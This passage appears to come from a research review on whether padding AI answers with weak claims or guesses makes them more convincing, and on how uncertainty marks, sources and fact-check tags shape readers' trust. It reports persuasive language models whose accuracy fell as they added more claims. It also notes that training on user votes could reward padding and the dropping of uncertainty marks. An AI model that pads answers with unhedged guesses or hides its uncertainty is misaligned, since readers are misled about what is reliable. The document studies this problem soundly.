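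The acceptance rate, the share of a code reviewer's findings that developers accept, is in one way a better measure than the precision of claims in a biography, because developers can dismiss comments that are true but trivial. It is also easy to misread, because developers dismiss real bugs when they are in a hurry, and the rate excludes bugs that the reviewer left out. A rising rate could mean that the reviewer has become more accurate, that it reports only the obvious bugs, or that developers have started to accept its findings without checking them.

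## Whether adding weaker claims makes an answer more convincing

Readers react to the whole list of claims in a long answer, so adding weaker claims could raise its score and still put them off. Research on chatbots suggests that people favour longer answers with more facts and citations, but older experiments in psychology and marketing often found that weak items in a list make the strong ones less convincing.

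### Votes for length and citations

Search Arena, part of the model-comparison website Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, both from models that can search the web, and lets them vote for one. In the paper *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025 to estimate how differences between two answers relate to the vote.

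Longer answers won more often. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 58% of the time. The unit is probably one standard deviation, the usual choice. For questions asking for a simple fact, the length coefficient was only 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which corresponds to about 55%.

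For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

These results are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Nobody tested the effect by adding citations to an answer, and answers with more irrelevant citations probably also have more text and more claims. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, so the results don't show that voters reward guesses.

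Voters also responded to content. Reasoning models generally won more votes, although they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. In a separate comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, the researchers hid the citations, and users still preferred the version with search for factual questions. In the Meta experiment, an automatic judge marked down padded answers, so human voters and judge models may rate answers differently, or the padding in that experiment may have been easier to notice.

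### More facts in political conversations

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the treatment groups, a model tried to persuade each participant to adopt an assigned position on one issue. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

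The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions.

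But the added claims were less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts in its arguments, it went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Those figures imply that only about half of the extra claims were accurate, yet the conversations were more persuasive with them.

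The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. Telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information also didn't significantly change how persuasive it was, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers lean towards seeing false claims as a by-product of making more claims.

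Neither result shows that participants discounted the false claims. If false claims persuaded as well as true ones, only the total number of claims would matter, which fits what the researchers found.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to padding. The researchers randomised the instructions, and telling a model to use facts can change which arguments it picks as well as how many. Some of the extra claims may have been strong arguments, whether true or false. Changing someone's opinion is also different from convincing them that an answer is good.

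### Adding and averaging

The persuasion results would make sense if people add up the reasons they hear, because even a weak reason would then make them more convinced. If they averaged the reasons instead, one weaker than the rest would make them less convinced. Counting an answer's supported claims is like adding, while measuring its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is like averaging.

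Averaging models in psychology give each item a strength s and a weight w, and often treat the person's starting opinion as one more item:

(w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …).

The table applies both rules to made-up strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, with equal weights.

| Strength of the reasons | Sum | Average | Average including a starting opinion of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 | 18 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
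| 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 9, 9, 7 | 25 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 9, 9, 5 | 23 | 7.7 | 5.8 |

The last column shows that a longer list can be more convincing even under averaging. Two reasons of strength 9 put the person's opinion at 6.0. Adding a third reason of strength 7 raises it, even though that reason is weaker than the first two, while adding one of strength 5 lowers it. A new reason raises the person's opinion only if its strength is above their current opinion, which rises as good reasons accumulate. Padding an answer with weak reasons should therefore do the most harm when the answer is already convincing.

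### Free songs and minor side effects

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) tested whether people who put a package together expect others to judge it by the average value of its items. The study asked 42 people what they would pay for an iPod with a cover. Those whose package also included a free song download offered $177 on average, compared with $242 from those whose package didn't. Another 12 people chose which package would seem more valuable, and 11 chose the one with the song.

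In a similar experiment, students rated the generosity of a $1,750 scholarship at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, but at 3.3 when it included an extra $15 for textbooks. The pattern also held for penalties, where a $750 fine for littering seemed more severe alone than with two hours of community service added. Even so, 25 of 29 government employees recommended the combination. When Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz added a second five-star amenity to a hotel's advertisement instead of a three-star one, the price people would pay did not fall. That check had only 19 participants, but it suggests that the weakness of the added item matters, not just the length of the list.

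Persuasive claims are closer to the contents of an AI answer than songs and scholarships are. In *"Top 10" Reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) compared real lists of ten reasons with shorter lists of only the strongest. Smokers who read the two strongest reasons to quit from a US government health campaign rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7. Those who read all ten, including weaker ones such as having better-smelling clothes, rated it at 3.9. Students were also more inclined to vote after reading three strong reasons than after reading ten of mixed strength. In the last study, the single best reason to attend the University of Michigan convinced people slightly more than a list of ten reasons, the last of which was its coffee houses.

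The largest samples come from *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017). US rules require drug advertisements to list common minor side effects along with serious ones. In the first of six experiments, 804 people heard either a 78-second advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta or the same advertisement without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects slightly less severe (5.43 out of 7, compared with 5.62). They also remembered more of the serious side effects, so inattention doesn't explain the difference.

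Printed advertisements and fact sheets for other drugs gave similar results. Across the experiments, the average difference in severity ratings was 0.285 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 58% of the time a person who saw only the serious side effects would give a higher severity rating than a person who saw the full list. In at least three of the experiments, however, the full list didn't make the drug detectably more attractive overall. Sivanathan and Kakkar infer greater attractiveness from a statistical link between the full list and attractiveness that runs through the severity ratings.

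In their final experiment, printing the serious side effects in large red type removed the dilution effect. People who saw this version gave an average severity rating of 5.84, compared with 5.52 for the plain full list and 5.85 for the list without minor side effects. In the averaging formula, this amounts to giving the minor items less weight. An AI answer that sets its main points apart from background detail might reduce dilution in the same way.

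The differences tend to be smaller in larger samples. On seven-point scales, the gap was 1.5 points among 34 smokers, 0.7 among 107 students asked about voting, 0.5 among 223 people asked about the university, and 0.2 in the Cymbalta experiment. This comparison is rough because the materials differ, but we would expect this pattern if small studies were published mainly when they found a large effect. A free song is also unlikely to take $65 off the value of an iPod. Weak items therefore seem more likely to have a small effect than a large one.

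### Attempts to repeat the dilution effect

The items added in these experiments were weak but relevant. The original dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981, concerns information with no bearing on the question. For example, Weaver, Hock and Garcia ask whether people expect less academically of a student who studies 30 hours a week after learning the student's favourite colour. Such information is closer to filler, like the general remarks about garden designers in the biography of Diego Suarez.

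Later tests have had mixed results. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, a preregistered study, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) had 796 people predict students' grades, with or without irrelevant details such as the student's cheerfulness, and found no dilution. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) found, across four studies with 2,535 people, that irrelevant details did make judgments of good and bad characters less extreme, more reliably for bad characters.

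The results may be mixed because the effect depends on what the extra details suggest. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that an irrelevant detail weakens a prediction about a person when it makes them seem less typical of the group, but can strengthen it when it makes them seem more typical. An irrelevant but scholarly-sounding detail in an AI-written biography could therefore make the answer seem more expert.

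*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that the effect arises partly because people assume, as they do in ordinary conversation, that a speaker mentions something for a reason. A reader who meets general remarks about garden design in a biography may look for their relevance, find none, and conclude (correctly, in Suarez's case) that the model had nothing better to offer.

*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* attributes the dilution effect to people overrating strong evidence when they see it alone, so their judgment of the longer list may not be mistaken. If that also applies to written answers, cutting filler could make readers more confident than the remaining claims justify.

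### When readers should add and when they should average

The two sets of results come from different situations, summarised in the table. Most of the experiments didn't measure what the fourth column describes, so its entries are judgments about the materials.

| Evidence | What people judged | Did they see an alternative? | Could they see which items were weak? | Effect of more items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
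| Search Arena | Whole AI answers | Yes | Often only by opening links | More votes |
| Political conversations | A political position | No | Probably not, for false claims | More persuasion |
| Top-ten lists | A recommended action | No | Yes | Less persuasion |
| Drug side effects | Severity | No | Yes | Lower severity |

Some of the difference could come from whether people see an alternative. In the presenter's paradox experiments, the people who assembled packages saw both versions, while the people who judged them saw only one. Anyone who sees both iPod packages can tell that the song is a free extra. Search Arena voters also see two answers, so extra detail in one can look like something the other lacks. Users usually get only one answer. Side-by-side votes may therefore overstate how much users like padding, and a developer who trains a model on such votes could end up with a model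 that writes longer answers than users want.

Comparison can't explain the persuasion experiments, because each participant had only one conversation. But the claims in those conversations arrived over several turns. Weaver, Hock and Garcia suggest that people may average the items in a single list but add them up when something divides the list, such as a page break or a delay, though they did not test this. A long answer delivered all at once looks more like their lists than like a conversation.

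Whether readers can tell that a claim is weak probably matters more, and they can usually tell with filler but not with guesses. Any reader can see that better-smelling clothes are a weaker reason to quit smoking than avoiding a heart attack, and that "The song was released" gives very little information. But a wrong birth year looks just like a right one. Claim 8 on the ten-claim list has a 0.35 probability of being true, yet if it is stated without a hedge, readers have no reason to give it less weight than claim 1, so it would count as a full-strength item under either rule. We should therefore expect readers to penalize obvious filler and reward guesses that aren't marked as uncertain.

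This prediction assumes that people read closely. Weaver, Hock and Garcia found that only people who enjoy thinking hard were put off by weak reasons to exercise. They also describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo on a proposed university exam. Students whom the exam would soon affect found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine false or misleading ones, while students with nothing at stake found the nine more persuasive. Casual readers may therefore take the number of claims as a sign of quality, even when the claims are visibly poor. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that a small piece of negative information can make people like a product more if they read its description with little effort.

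Checking gives readers a reason to punish guesses. Someone who catches a false claim may doubt the rest of the answer, so the loss can be much larger than what the claim would have added. Suppose that each claim the reader accepts adds 1 point of conviction and each false claim the reader catches costs 9. If the reader catches a share c of the false claims, a claim with probability p of being true adds

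1 − 10c(1 − p)

points on average. Adding it makes the answer more convincing when p is above 1 − 1/(10c). For a reader who catches every error, the threshold is 0.9, the same as under the earlier scoring rule that deducts 9 points for a false claim. It falls to 0.5 if the reader catches one error in five, and to 0 if the reader catches one in ten or fewer. Even a reader who is very unforgiving about errors does little to discourage guessing unless they check often.

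None of the experiments on dilution or the presenter's paradox described here used answers written by a language model. Search Arena used real AI answers but didn't control what they contained, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied the instructions without controlling the strength of each claim. A direct test would give each group of readers a different version of the same AI answer (unpadded, with added filler or with added guesses) and let some readers check the claims.

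## What readers do when uncertain claims are marked

Marking uncertain claims could keep readers from treating guesses as facts. A model can hedge in words, print a number beside each claim to show its confidence, or colour the doubtful text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a long answer as calibrated for a reader if it enables them to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Experimenters have measured such forecasts less often than trust in the model, agreement with its answers or the accuracy of a final decision.

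### What readers infer from the wording

Without marks, readers can barely tell when a model is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. At distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

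In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations worded to show that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Readers' confidence followed the wording, but it also rose with length, although length did not indicate accuracy. Confidence was highest for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, lower for short ones, and lowest for a bare nine-word statement. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

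The hedges in this experiment carried no information about the model's confidence, because each question appeared with all three wordings. To estimate the effect of honest hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at picking out errors. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because no participant read a whole series of honest hedges or could learn that they were reliable.

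The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve even in that subset, but they had little room to improve. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a 40% chance and splits the other 60% evenly among three options. A perfectly calibrated reader who knows nothing about the subject should still pick the model's answer. Most participants did much the same, agreeing with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. So beliefs can become more accurate while decisions stay the same. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study with the same pattern. Confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because the scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence.

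### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

A single hedge at the start of an answer can't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three displays that differed in how precisely they showed where the doubt was. The participants were 192 US adults, mostly graduates, and none had a medical job. They answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. They could also open links in the answer or search the web.

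A control group of 48 saw plain answers. Three more groups of 48 saw the same answers with uncertainty marked, each with a different display. The whole-answer display was a bar showing one percentage. The relation-level display was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The token-level display put red shading behind individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

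| Display | Agreed with the model | Said they relied on the AI's answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 67.5% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole-answer | 65.7% | 64.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Relation-level | 66.9% | 74.3% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Token-level | 73.0% | 63.5% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Token-level marks raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose about equally for right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%), so the marks made people accept more answers but didn't help them tell right from wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people locally, which would make sense if most of the text is unshaded. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. A model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician", which shades a harmless word, and then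 give a false date high probability, which leaves it unshaded. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The rise in agreement only just reached statistical significance. Comparing three displays with the control group on ten measures takes thirty tests, and one or two of those would reach significance by chance even if the displays had no effect.

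The relation-level diagram had a clearer effect on checking. Participants who saw it checked less: they opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (odds ratio 0.81). Less checking matters because, as with the exam questions, readers who doubt the model's answer have no reason to switch to another unless they check it or already know something about the subject.

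However, participants with the diagram searched more often when the model was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), while the control group showed no significant difference. Much of the drop in searching therefore seems to have come from questions where a search was least useful. The size of the drop in link clicks is less certain, because the paper also gives click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%.

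The whole-answer and relation-level displays also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, while the token-level display had no significant effect. Some loss of confidence was probably justified, since the control group rated its confidence above 4 out of 5 and got a third of the questions wrong. But the researchers found no sign that confidence fell more on the questions the model got wrong, and none of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

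Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the overconfident estimates that current models produce, so their experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to well-calibrated numbers. The displays also differ in both format and detail. A diagram of arguments for and against may discourage checking because it looks thorough, whatever percentages it contains.

Marking uncertain claims helped much more in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). An AI search tool reported an implausibly small cargo space for a large SUV, and highlighting the figure as low-confidence more than doubled the share of people who made the right decision on that task. The figure already looked odd and people could settle it with a follow-up question, whereas neither is true of hard medical questions.

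### Sources, contradictions and fact-checks

Sources let readers check whether a claim is true, beyond the caution that a hedge suggests. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions along with a fictional AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over right and wrong AI answers.

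| The answer came with | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Own answer correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so opening one may not explain the whole difference.

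Readers also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

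Hedging only the doubtful answers should help readers spot errors if the model's confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with language models as the readers. They rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound unsure, varying the share of hedged answers from none to all, and had other models judge whether each answer was correct. Their score for these judgments gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and to easy and hard ones, and random judgments score 0.5. Hedging typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and the score was usually highest when either none or all of the answers were hedged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence didn't identify the errors well enough for selective hedging to help.

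Zhu and colleagues then had a stronger model check each claim in the explanation and flag the errors in the text. On factual questions, this raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The information behind a mark therefore seems to matter more than its wording, at least for AI readers. They did not test hedges on people. In their human study, 19 students judged answers to maths problems and were right 84% of the time without the model's explanation and 81% with it.

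### Choosing what to check in a long answer

In a long answer, readers also have to decide which of many claims are worth checking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people do this without any marks. Each participant read three long answers by Qwen3-8B and highlighted whatever seemed doubtful. They often highlighted exact dates, names and numbers, as well as vague wording and contradictions. This suggests that readers don't always give unmarked guesses full weight, though these readers were told to look for problems.

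Readers chose what to do next based on how much effort it would take. They wanted to look up precise facts and to ask the model about vague passages. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they preferred to ask the model for a rewrite, compare the passage with another model's version, or give up on it. They left some minor doubts unresolved. Several wanted a system to show the most doubtful parts first.

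Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful phrases, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. They tested it with 18 people, who each had to verify two answers for a teammate and could make only five checks per answer. One answer came with U-Lens, and the other had a label on every sentence giving its estimated support as low, medium or high.

With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 29 minutes with the labels. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Neither average is possible for whole-number counts from 18 people, so some data must be missing. People judged the checked statements correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. U-Lens clearly helped people find errors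 and may have helped them judge what they found. Both versions had marks, so the comparison doesn't test whether marks are better than plain text.

### What readers make of unmarked claims

U-Lens saved time partly because people ignored the unmarked parts of the answer. One participant said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on locating doubtful text, warns that readers may assume the unhighlighted text has been checked. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because consistency checks miss it.

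Psychologists have measured this effect with news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.032. Untagged headlines, true and false alike, were rated 0.011 higher than in a group that saw no tags.

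A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 30% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines had a bold "FALSE" stamp, people would consider sharing 16% of the stamped false headlines and 36% of the unstamped ones. When true headlines also had "TRUE" stamps, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps, presumably because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline.

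Some increase in belief is reasonable. Suppose that a share t of an answer's claims are true, and that marks catch a share c of the false ones and never fall on true ones. An unmarked claim is then true with probability

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)).

If 70% of the claims are true and the marks catch half of the false ones, a reader should give an unmarked claim an 82% chance of being true. A reader who mistakenly thinks the marks catch 90% of the false claims will put that chance at 96% and trust unmarked claims too much.

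The headline experiments also suggest what share of errors must be marked for marking to be worthwhile. If the two effects stayed the same size however many headlines were tagged, warning tags would reduce overall belief in false headlines once about 26% of those headlines were tagged, and reduce sharing once about 32% were. These figures are rough because people would probably read more into a missing tag if tags were common.

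None of the experiments on AI answers described here measured how marking some claims changes belief in the unmarked ones. The consumer search study compared highlighting only low-confidence figures with highlighting both high- and low-confidence ones, which resembles the headline comparison between "FALSE" stamps alone and both stamps. Each version more than doubled accuracy on the task with the error, but that result measures how people respond to a marked figure. If the headline results carry over, putting a number beside every claim should be safer than marking only the doubtful ones, because readers would have no unmarked claims to assume had been checked.

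### From a calibrated list to calibrated beliefs

Readers would still have to understand the numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, who interpreted a confidence percentage in conflicting ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked.

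These readings can differ widely. Suppose a ten-claim answer is marked 80%. If that is the chance that every claim is true, each claim is about 98% likely to be true, assuming the claims are independent and equally likely. If it is the share of claims that are true, two of the ten are false. Putting a number beside each claim removes this ambiguity, but readers may still wrongly assume that a high number means someone has checked the claim.

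Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people on gardening, maths and medical questions. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that factuality scores raised trust in the model with all six designs tested. In an exploratory analysis, trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. This could reflect better-informed trust, but it could also occur because ratings often move towards the average when people give them a second time.

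Readers may not want the marks. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), people preferred answers that did not mark which statements were true and which were false over answers that did. Training a model on readers' votes could therefore teach it to stop marking uncertain claims.

A list of claims with calibrated confidence levels, some high and some low, probably moves readers' beliefs in the right direction, as the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but none of these experiments shows that the beliefs end up calibrated. The missing test would give people a long answer with a well-calibrated confidence beside each claim, then ask them how likely each claim is to be true. It would also need one group who saw the same claims without numbers and another who saw only the claims above a confidence cut-off.

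The test should also question people again some days later. Steyvers, Villavicencio, Kim and their colleagues all took their measurements while participants were working through the questions, so their results can't show whether people later remember a claim together with its hedge. Suppose a reader remembers the first seven claims on the ten-claim list but forgets their probabilities and believes them all. Based on the list's probabilities, we would expect about 1.5 of those beliefs to be false, compared with about 0.3 if the model had shown only the four claims above 0.8. Including claims 5 to 7 is therefore much riskier if readers forget the hedges sooner than the claims.
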